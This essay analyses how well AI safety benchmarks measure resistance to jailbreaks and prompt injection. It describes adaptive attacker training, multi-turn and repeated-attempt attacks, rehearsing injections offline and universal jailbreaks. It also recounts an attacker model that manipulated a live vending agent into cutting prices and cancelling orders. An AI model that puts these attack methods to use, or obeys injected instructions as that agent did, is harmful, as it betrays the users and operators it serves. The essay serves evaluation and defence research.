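The method developed by He and colleagues rewards the attacker for strategies that earlier examples don't cover. It also trains the defending model to check each action against the user's request. The adaptive search succeeded 50.0% of the time against a model trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone, 17.5% after training on the more varied attacks, and 7.5% with the full method. The last figure represents three successful attacks in 40 cases. He and colleagues were also testing their own defence, although they did use adaptive attacks.

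### Training attacker and defender against each other

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem with a much larger version of the approach that worked for images. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, again including Milad Nasr) describes an attacking model that trains at the same time as the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as an agent leaking private data. The defending models earn theirs by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one trick, GPT-Red has to find another. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

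Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing of attacks as He and colleagues. Their attacker often settled on a small class of attacks when it faced only one defender, so they gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run against nine models, attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each model. In a separate controlled experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed one.

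OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's accompanying post *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Only 0.05% of its direct injections, which are placed in the user's own message, worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

That 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. To see whether the resistance carried over, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain, and the entire domain of agentic coding, out of training. On this held-out material, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some test items have faulty grading, so no model could reach 100% on them. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's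 fresh attempts in the competition scenarios succeeded, and replays of the human attacks from that competition all failed.

This partly answers the charge of overfitting. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in kinds of task that its injection training had not included, and a model that had only memorised templates probably would not have done so. But most of the new attacks still came from GPT-Red, and the human attacks were replays, so that part of the test was static. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a test can be fully adaptive within the techniques it covers and still overstate robustness because it omits others.

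Replaying old attacks can prove little about a model's security, as research at Google DeepMind shows. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that human attacks from the same competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But a group of AI agents that shared notes still found working injections against even the most robust models in the tests, which included four versions of Gemini without its outer protections. The injected instructions asked for harmless actions, so the same models might resist harmful ones better.

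A better check on GPT-5.6 is an attacker that OpenAI did not train. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes one trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-5.6 Terra, a less robust member of the family. During training, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0%. Without further training, it reached 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 16.7% on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers could not afford to train it on Sol, and nobody has reported results from such training. It is also unclear how much Terra was trained against GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues do not distinguish between sizes of GPT-5.6. Still, the rise on Terra is consistent with a new attacker finding weaknesses that GPT-Red had missed.

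GPT-Red has done much less to address the misuse of models by their own users. Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks spread over several messages, and their main results on GPT-5.6 concern prompt injections. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity got past GPT-5.6 despite its training with GPT-Red.

### Whether a real attacker would manage it

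Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and they state that they did not study how hard it was. But real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that fails against a well-funded laboratory may still stop nearly everyone who tries.

The reply has some merit because the study gave attackers unusually favourable conditions. When they attacked filters, they received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a company would not normally show to a customer. Their accounts also stayed open however many suspicious messages they sent.

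But the successful searches did not need very many queries. Against the defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table, the median successful search needed between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. On GPT-5 Mini it needed between 38 and 110. These medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed. *PIArena* (2026) reports that another adaptive attack needed an average of one or two rounds against most of the defences it was tried on, including PromptGuard, PIGuard and Data Sentinel, and took about eight seconds per case.

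Account monitoring also protects less against injections than against jailbreaks. Someone who plans an injection can rehearse it on their own copy of the system and send the victim only the finished version. GPT-Red did this to an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It refined its attacks in a simulation, then made the live agent cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that same price and cancel another customer's order. A person seeking help with a weapon can't rehearse privately on a closed model, because every attempt goes through the developer's servers.

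The number of attempts an attacker makes can matter a great deal when a defence is stronger. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that made up to 500 rounds of attempts to get models to disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself to withhold the information failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so a test that stopped at 200 would have passed them. Output filtering prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, though a filter can detect a known secret much more easily than it can detect every form of dangerous advice.

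*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring a break-in by the computation it takes, so that researchers can compare attacks that work in very different ways. The objection about budgets is a good reason to measure this, but it doesn't make the original near-zero rates trustworthy. Those rates came mostly from fixed attacks, or from general-purpose ones run on a small budget, so they don't show how much computation an adaptive attacker would need.

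## The same models scored with and without adversarial pressure

A refusal rate and a red team's success rate usually come from different prompts, judges and organisations, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much difference the attackers made. A better method is to score the same models with and without adversarial pressure, changing as little else as possible. Three studies since October 2025 have tried this. In each, most models did worse under pressure, but only one study kept nearly everything else the same.

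### MLCommons' resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. They sent 1,200 plain requests in twelve hazard categories to 39 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. A judge, itself a language model, labelled each reply as violating or non-violating. The researchers then put every request through each of a set of known jailbreak techniques, sent the results to the same models, and had the same judge label the new replies. The resilience gap is

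gap = s₀ − s₁

where s₀ is the share of non-violating replies to the plain requests and s₁ is the share under attack, with every technique counting equally.

In the category for chemical, biological, nuclear and other indiscriminate weapons, the models averaged 79.90% on plain requests and 56.38% under attack, a drop of 23.52 percentage points. Over all twelve categories, the average fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and none of the 39 systems matched its plain-request score. On MLCommons' five-grade scale, 29 systems lost one grade and six lost two.

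All the attacks were public. They put the request inside a template, such as a fictional scenario, or disguised it through encoding or translation. Goel and colleagues left out attacks that an algorithm computes against a particular model, as well as conversations of several messages. Nobody changed an attack after seeing a refusal, so the test with adversarial pressure was as static as the one without it, and a gap of zero between the two scores would show only that a system resists known attacks.

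Averaging over the techniques also hides how much each one's effect varies between systems. All but one technique cut at least one system's score by over 30 points, and all but one raised at least one other system's score. A real attacker can pick the technique that suits the model. Goel and colleagues warn that they did not design the grades to assess risk.

The judge's errors could also exaggerate the gap, because the same judge can make different mistakes in the two conditions. On a small labelled set covering all the attack techniques, it passed 17.1% of violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of non-violating ones. At that second error rate, even a model that behaved perfectly would score only 70.3%, yet the average baseline was 79.89%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of replies to plain requests, and that difference alone would produce a gap.

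A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the error rates from the labelled set held for the attacked models, their true non-violating rate s would satisfy

0.703s + 0.171(1 − s) = 0.6007

which gives s of about 0.81, slightly above the measured baseline. It would be rash to conclude that the attacks did nothing. The labelled set started from only 921 items, and its replies may have been harder to judge than most. The weakest technique also barely changed the scores, so the judge does not mark down every disguised request. But the size of the gap is far less certain than its two decimal places imply.

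MLCommons (2026) followed in February with version 0.7, a method for classifying jailbreaks before choosing which to test. Version 0.7 still covers only single messages. Goel and colleagues had planned a full version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June MLCommons's benchmark page still showed results for the original 39 systems.

### Cisco's two tests of closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed commercial models for the network company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the models also faced 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt between messages. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models, including all eight whose rates differed by more than 15 points between the two tests.

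| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
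| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

Amazon's three Nova models are exceptions because multi-turn attacks broke them less often than single-turn prompts did. An attacker who can send several messages can always start with the single-turn prompt, so with the same goals and scoring, multi-turn attacks should succeed at least as often. The two tests must therefore differ in something other than pressure, and that difference was enough to shift Nova Lite's result by about 35 points.

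Several factors could explain the results. The single-turn prompts were already attacks that used methods such as impersonation and rewording, and Cisco's team had deliberately included ones with high success rates. The tests also covered different subjects. Hate speech and profanity were among the weakest areas in the single-turn test, while the conversations included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Attacks in the conversations succeeded 3.70% of the time for bomb threats and 61.33% for murder, the lowest and highest rates, so a different mix of subjects could change a model's overall rate several-fold.

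The units also differ. The multi-turn rate is per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If the successes were spread across many conversations, the share of conversations in which the attacker won at least once would be much higher than the rate in the table. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing records and did not recheck them.

Nobody can therefore say how much of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% came from pressure alone. Some of it probably did, because at least ten of the 15 models, including all five Claude models, did worse in conversation. But Conley and Chang's "ninefold increase" comes from comparing two different tests, and the Nova results show that the difference between the tests can outweigh an effect that large.

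The report suggests that buyers demand multi-turn results from vendors or commission such tests themselves. This advice is reasonable, but Cisco sells AI security products and stands to gain if buyers follow it. Cisco also tested the models without the filters that surround a finished product. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it, but her report does not measure the reduction.

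The result for reasoning is easier to interpret because it compares one model with itself on the same tests. With reasoning on, a model works through a request before it answers. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, this cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 45 points over several hundred attacks. But this is a result for one model, and many attacks still succeeded with reasoning on. Evaluators need to report the setting as well as the model with each safety score, since a customer may turn reasoning off for speed without knowing that this doubles the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

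### The same scenarios with one round or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) avoided most of these problems by varying only the number of rounds. Its benchmark tests attacks on agents, not requests for dangerous information. Of its 21 scenarios, 11 are prompt injections and six are attempts to make a model leak private data. In one scenario, a model helps decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker controls the author's reply to the reviewers. The models had no real tools, so an attack counted as successful if a program detected a forbidden output, such as an undeserved approval or a leaked password.

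Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. The attacking model wrote a text, saw the defender's response and the score, and tried again, up to 15 times. The defender began every round with no memory of the earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
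| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same recorded contests, counted up to different rounds, so the subjects, judge and models are identical and the difference must come from the extra rounds. (An earlier summary by Jain and colleagues, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gave slightly higher 15-round rates of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The contests were limited to 15 rounds because of cost, and the success rate was still rising at that point.

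The near-zero result in the first round is partly due to the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which favours scenarios where attacks fail in the first round. The benchmark is good evidence that a first-round score can miss weaknesses, but it is not a reliable guide to how often that happens in agents generally.

An attacker with 15 attempts has more chances to succeed even if it learns nothing from them. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with two kinds of attacker, both limited to 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while the one that couldn't see them won none. At least in these scenarios, nearly all of the gain came from adapting.

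Memory can help the defender as well. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, again in three scenarios. It fell further, to 14.8%, when they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, although they meant this to help the attacker. In a long conversation, the model can see the attacker's failed attempts. Attackers can remove that record by starting a new conversation, unless the company monitors their accounts. The same model can therefore get quite different results on a multi-turn test in one conversation and an adaptive test across many.

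Jain and colleagues also replayed the attacker's messages, unchanged, from 62 contests the attacker had won. The messages worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten but only 11.8% against the other two models. Messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The original target resisted about a third of the replays, so a failed replay does not prove that the weakness is fixed.

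### Whether static tests rank models correctly

A static test that overstates the safety of two models may still help a buyer choose between them if it ranks the safer one first. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) checked such rankings by generating new prompts and comparing the resulting ranking with one from older, fixed tests. A language model wrote harmful requests based on records of real AI incidents. The researchers then kept the requests that separated models well, judging by the answers of models they left out of the final ranking.

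They measured agreement between rankings mainly with Kendall's τ (tau). Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The ranking of models by their average score on seven fixed refusal tests agreed with their ranking on fresh prompts at τ = 0.670, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order. Agreement was 0.732 on the subset of fresh prompts written directly from incidents and 0.735 on the subset of altered versions. Spearman's coefficient, another common measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.851 for the full comparison, so a figure quoted without the name of its coefficient could mislead. Separate runs of the prompt generator produced rankings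 that agreed at about 0.93. The drop from 0.93 to 0.67 is probably due to a real difference between old and new prompts, not just noise in the new ones.

The agreement vanished when Deniz and colleagues used the overall safety score from the same fixed tests. That score averages the seven refusal tests with two that look for harmful language in a model's output, and its τ with the fresh ranking was −0.016. The two extra tests had weak negative correlations with the fresh ranking, and neither was clearly different from zero. They could still distort the average, probably because refusal scores bunch near the top, so the tests with the widest spread determine the order. Deniz and colleagues say that models that refuse a lot do badly on these two tests because they produce little text to score, but it isn't obvious why a short, polite refusal should count against a model.

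Mixing different kinds of test distorted the ranking less on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Its published average includes an over-refusal test, on which models that refused more of the fresh harmful prompts tended to do worse (τ = −0.511). Over ten models, the average still agreed with the fresh ranking at τ = 0.600, and HarmBench alone reached 0.644. So an old public benchmark with prompts whose intent is obvious can still predict roughly how models will rank on new prompts.

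These coefficients warrant some caution because the paper reports conflicting scores. Its main ranking lists Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with a safety rate of 85.5% on the fresh prompts, but its comparison of judges lists the same model at 13.5%, supposedly under the same judge. Several other models have smaller but still large discrepancies. Some models' ranks depend on which figure is right, so the second and third decimal places of τ mean little here.

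Cisco's results are compatible with those from SSP-Bench because a static benchmark can predict how models rank on another static benchmark without predicting how they rank in a conversation with an attacker. Deniz and colleagues replaced the questions in SSP-Bench but kept the type of test, so the fresh prompts are still single messages that nobody changes in response to a refusal. Cisco changed the type of test, and Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn scores do not reliably predict multi-turn ones.

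The contradiction is also smaller than it looks. The two tests rank 23 of the 36 pairs in the same order for the nine models in Cisco's table above, which gives a τ of 0.28. That understates the agreement among all 15 models, because the table includes every model with a large change and omits four Claude models that did well on both tests. Without the three Nova models, the tests rank 13 of the remaining 15 pairs in the same order, and τ rises to 0.73. Six models are too few for that figure to be strong evidence. Still, most of the changes in order come from the Nova models, whose results most clearly reflect a difference between the tests, so Cisco's data are weak evidence that conversation itself changes the order.

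A single-prompt test can rank models correctly and still understate the gap between them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scored half a percentage point apart on single prompts, so a buyer could reasonably have treated them as equals. In multi-turn conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

There may also be no single ranking of models that holds across scenarios. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, agreement between the rankings from different scenarios was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W, which is related to τ but handles more than two rankings). Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 overall, though its lead over GPT-5.4 was within the margin of error. In a larger follow-up, attackers in a scenario about protecting a password beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three.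 In the scenario about accepting a paper, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. Choosing a model to guard passwords by its overall score would therefore have meant choosing Opus, the weakest of the three at that task.

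## One attempt and many attempts: two public safety trackers

Two companies launched public AI safety trackers on 1 December 2026. Both trackers test models with attacks as well as plain requests. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company best known for ranking models by intelligence, introduced the Safety Index, which gives each model a single score. Gray Swan, a start-up that runs red-teaming competitions, reports each test separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan's headline figure is the chance that an attack succeeds on the first attempt. The contests run by Jain and colleagues showed that a first attempt can reveal little, so readers also need to know what this figure implies for an attacker who makes ten or a hundred attempts.

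### An index and a break rate

The Safety Index combines five tests. Four are public: FORTRESS, on weapons, terrorism and crime; CyberSecEval, on cyberattacks; Iris Safety; and OR-Bench, on over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes two lists of prompts, one of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects and one of toxic requests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth test to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It plans to add more sophisticated techniques, so for now a good result probably means resistance to attacks that developers already know.

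The score is a mean of two rates, weighted towards refusals. In its simplest form, such a mean is

S = wR + (1 − w)C

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, C is the share of harmless requests that it answers, and w is more than ½. The choice of w can decide which model wins. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. With w at 0.6, the second model leads by 92.0 to 86.8. With w at 0.8, the first leads by 92.4 to 91.0. (These weights are only examples.) A buyer who wants to know how a model holds up under attack should look at the adversarial test alone, because a strong score elsewhere can hide a weak one there.

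Artificial Analysis limited the first version to requests that nearly everyone considers harmful and that have no legitimate use. This makes it easier to agree on the right answer, but it leaves out most dual-use requests, where deciding whether to refuse is hardest.

Gray Swan uses a simpler measure, which is how often one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Its researchers send each model single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. They keep the test items private and draw attacks from public competitions, where participants don't know which model they are attacking. Gray Swan has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes.

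People adapted those attacks to the models in the competitions. If Gray Swan replays them against a newer model, the test is partly static. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, winning messages seldom worked on models other than their original target. A low break rate on a new model may therefore understate how often the same people could break it by attacking it directly.

The two trackers can give a model conflicting results without either being wrong, so the difference between their scores is not meaningful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect 0% on Gray Swan's chemical test but would lose marks on the Safety Index for every harmless request it declined. A model that responded very well to ordinary users but had one reusable weakness could do well on the index and badly on the chemical test.

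### Partners, prizes and filters

Some of the companies behind the trackers also make models that the trackers score. Nvidia, which publishes the open-weight Nemotron models, developed a taxonomy of AI risks with Microsoft, and the Safety Index incorporates it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Another 24 organisations supported the work, including Cisco, Hugging Face and Gray Swan itself. The partners also influenced the index's scope by identifying the harms that concerned them most.

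Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Nvidia also worked with Gray Swan, and that the two companies introduced 12 new tests, bringing Gray Swan's total to 17. Gray Swan told reporters that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, according to the news site iAfrica. Its results so far don't seem to favour Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November competition. But the tracker's five areas of general risk match those in Nvidia and Microsoft's taxonomy almost word for word, so the two trackers' agreement about what to measure isn't independent evidence that they chose well.

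A bigger problem for comparing models is how Artificial Analysis handles filters. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters there, but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is a reasonable way to simulate a motivated attacker, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. But an open-weight model with equally good refusal training might score lower than a closed one, and a company that added its own filters to it would get better protection than the score suggests.

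Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that the bare model still matters. He told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment by default. iAfrica reports that the tracker found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones.

Filters can change the result of a refusal test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model, with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. Versions with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. A tester with access only to the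 finished product would have seen every request refused from the start and missed the weakness.

Ratings also go out of date, because a break rate measured before a developer changes a model may not apply afterwards. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted how GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol respond to high-risk requests after seeing the models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

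### From one attempt to a hundred

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, k of them fail in a row with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table uses Gray Swan's published rates for one attempt. The formula gives the figures for 10 and 100 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

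| Model | Misuse | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Biological | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

On chemical misuse, a single attempt is about four times as likely to break Google's Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who makes 100 attempts would probably break both. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/p, about 71 for Astra and 18 for Neon. This difference helps a defender only if something is likely to stop the attacker before they succeed.

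Account monitoring might. Suppose a developer closes an account after any failed attempt with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is then

p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 2.9% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is 23%, compared with near certainty for one who can keep trying forever. Closing accounts protects less if the attacker can open new ones. Using five accounts in turn would raise the chance to about 73%. The calculation doesn't apply to someone running an open-weight model at home, because there is no account to close.

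Published results for larger numbers of attempts are less detailed. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, but it gives no rates. For prompt injection, it gives rates within 15 attacks, from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

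A break rate needs to be reported with its number of attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's rate for injections and GPT-6.2 Sol's rate for chemical misuse are both 2.3%, but Argon's is for 15 attacks and Sol's is for one. If attempts against Sol were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 30% of the time. This doesn't show that Argon is safer, because the attacks also differ.

### Why attempts are not independent

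Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt competition ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 157,308 of the messages (2.8%) broke a model. According to the formula, someone who sends 1,260 messages with a 2.8% chance of success each time has less than one chance in a trillion of failing every time. Yet only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded.

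(Gray Swan lists these totals under the November competition, and they can't be totals for all 19. Those competitions produced 8.5 million conversations, which must contain more than 5.7 million messages. One small discrepancy remains, because Gray Swan gives the number of models in the November competition as both 24 and 26.)

Uneven effort probably explains part of the result. In an open online competition, many people are likely to try a few messages and leave, while a minority send thousands. If nearly everyone who failed had sent only a few, the totals could even be consistent with independent attempts. The totals show that the formula fails for an average participant, but we can't tell from them alone how much of the failure comes from differences in skill.

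The chance of success varied by model in the same competition, where 0.3% of attempts broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It surely varies by attacker and harmful goal too. An average of 2.9% could describe a population in which everyone has a 2.9% chance per attempt, or one in which a few people succeed often and the rest never do. The hypothetical cases below all have the same average success rate for one attempt and assume that each person's own chance stays constant.

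| Who can succeed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 2.9% of the time | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Half the attackers, 5.8% of the time | 2.9% | 22% | 50% |
| One attacker in ten, 29% of the time | 2.9% | 10% | 10% |

The last two columns give the chance that an attacker picked at random succeeds at least once. When attackers vary in this way, the result is always lower than the formula's answer, because repeated attempts add little for attackers who have little or no chance. The lower result isn't necessarily reassuring, because the average rate hides the tenth of attackers who succeed 29% of the time, and a developer worried about skilled attackers should care about that group.

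Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, making success more likely than the formula gives. If an attacker starts with a 2.9% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 54%, about twice what the formula gives. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, nearly all of the gain from extra attempts came from adapting, so the effect can be large.

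In the November competition, each user message counts as an attempt. The early messages in a long conversation may only prepare for the one that works, which lowers the attack success rate per message. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include whole multi-turn attacks, so their rates may not use the same unit as the competition's 2.8%.

Successes also tend to cluster. The 1,179 successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, as one would expect if people reused what worked, though they could also have reached that average by sending thousands of messages. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has worked on jailbreaks with most of the leading AI companies, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Someone who needed 20 harmful answers and had an independent 2.9% chance of getting each would need about 690 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, they might need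 little more than 20. If the person who discovers the jailbreak shares it, other people's chance of success also rises sharply without any effort of their own.

So the formula overstates the danger from a crowd of mostly unskilled people and understates the danger from someone who learns quickly or finds a reusable method.

### The same prompt with different answers

Attackers can also succeed by luck, simply by sending the same prompt again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore bring a refusal in one conversation and a harmful answer in the next. A tester can instead make the software always take the most likely token, a setting called greedy decoding. This makes the test easier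 to repeat, but it misses the other answers the model could give.

Two models can both refuse under greedy decoding while giving very different odds to a harmful answer. To measure those odds, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful answer y

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and answers have a fixed maximum length. H is simply the chance that a randomly drawn answer is harmful. In their illustration, the most likely answer is a safe refusal, but the harmful alternatives add up to 28%.

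There are far too many possible answers to add up, so Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of the likeliest ones. At each step they keep the most probable tokens until these cover a chosen share of the probability, up to a maximum number of branches. A judge labels the answers at the ends of the branches, and the researchers add the probabilities of the harmful ones. The discarded branches might contain harmful answers too, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer if the judge's labels are right. Even keeping 95% of the probability at each of 20 steps guarantees only 36% coverage of the total probability.

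Kapoor and colleagues tried this on 100 harmful requests and four small open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every model refused every request under greedy decoding, so they would have looked equally safe on a conventional test. The measured chance of a harmful answer was 0.4% for two versions of Qwen and 21.1% for Mistral, about fifty times higher. The researchers describe the spread across all four models as two orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold.

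The formula for repeated attempts does apply here. When someone sends the same prompt to an unchanged model in new conversations, with the same settings, each answer is independent of the others. If a request has a 21.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, at least one of ten tries would succeed 91% of the time, compared with 4% of the time if the chance is 0.4%. An attacker who knows nothing about jailbreaks can resend a prompt, and a benchmark that sends each prompt once can't detect harmful answers that appear only on later tries.

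Kapoor and colleagues wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest chance of a harmful answer that any template produced. It was about 91% for both Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. Mistral had been by far the most likely of the three to answer a plain request harmfully, yet it was slightly less vulnerable to the most effective template. A model's chance of answering a plain request harmfully is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will resist an attack.

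Sampling many answers can hide differences between models, just as sampling only one can. The researchers also sampled 100 answers for each request and template, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. The attack success rate was then 100% for both Qwen models and Mistral. With 1,800 answers per request, even a model with a 0.4% chance of giving a harmful answer each time would give at least one 99.9% of the time, so this measure could hardly have shown a difference between the models.

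The method needs a model's token probabilities, which open-weight models provide. For a closed model that doesn't reveal them, a tester has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the harmful answers. This takes many attempts when harmful answers are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt has less than a 0.4% chance of getting a harmful answer, the tester would need about 750 harmless answers in a row.

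## How long experts need to break safeguards against biological misuse

A success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a skilled team can do when it has time to study one system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also records how long its experts work before they find a universal jailbreak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its experts had found one in every system they tested, but the search had become much slower. AISI needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours from another released six months later.

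### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, and the answers are about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The attacks in the two tests performed similarly, but the expert in the first test found and exploited a weakness that was already public, while the expert in the second had to develop a new attack.

The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a lot to rest on two searches. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may come from different companies, and it gives one time for each. Suppose the time to a first break varies as randomly as the wait for a rare event (an exponential distribution). If R is the measured ratio between two single times, the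 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of the averages is

R/39 to 39R

With R at 42, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 1,640. Expert searches probably vary less than this interval allows for, and the switch from a public weakness to a new attack also suggests greater difficulty. The second system was therefore very likely harder to break, but how much harder is unknown.

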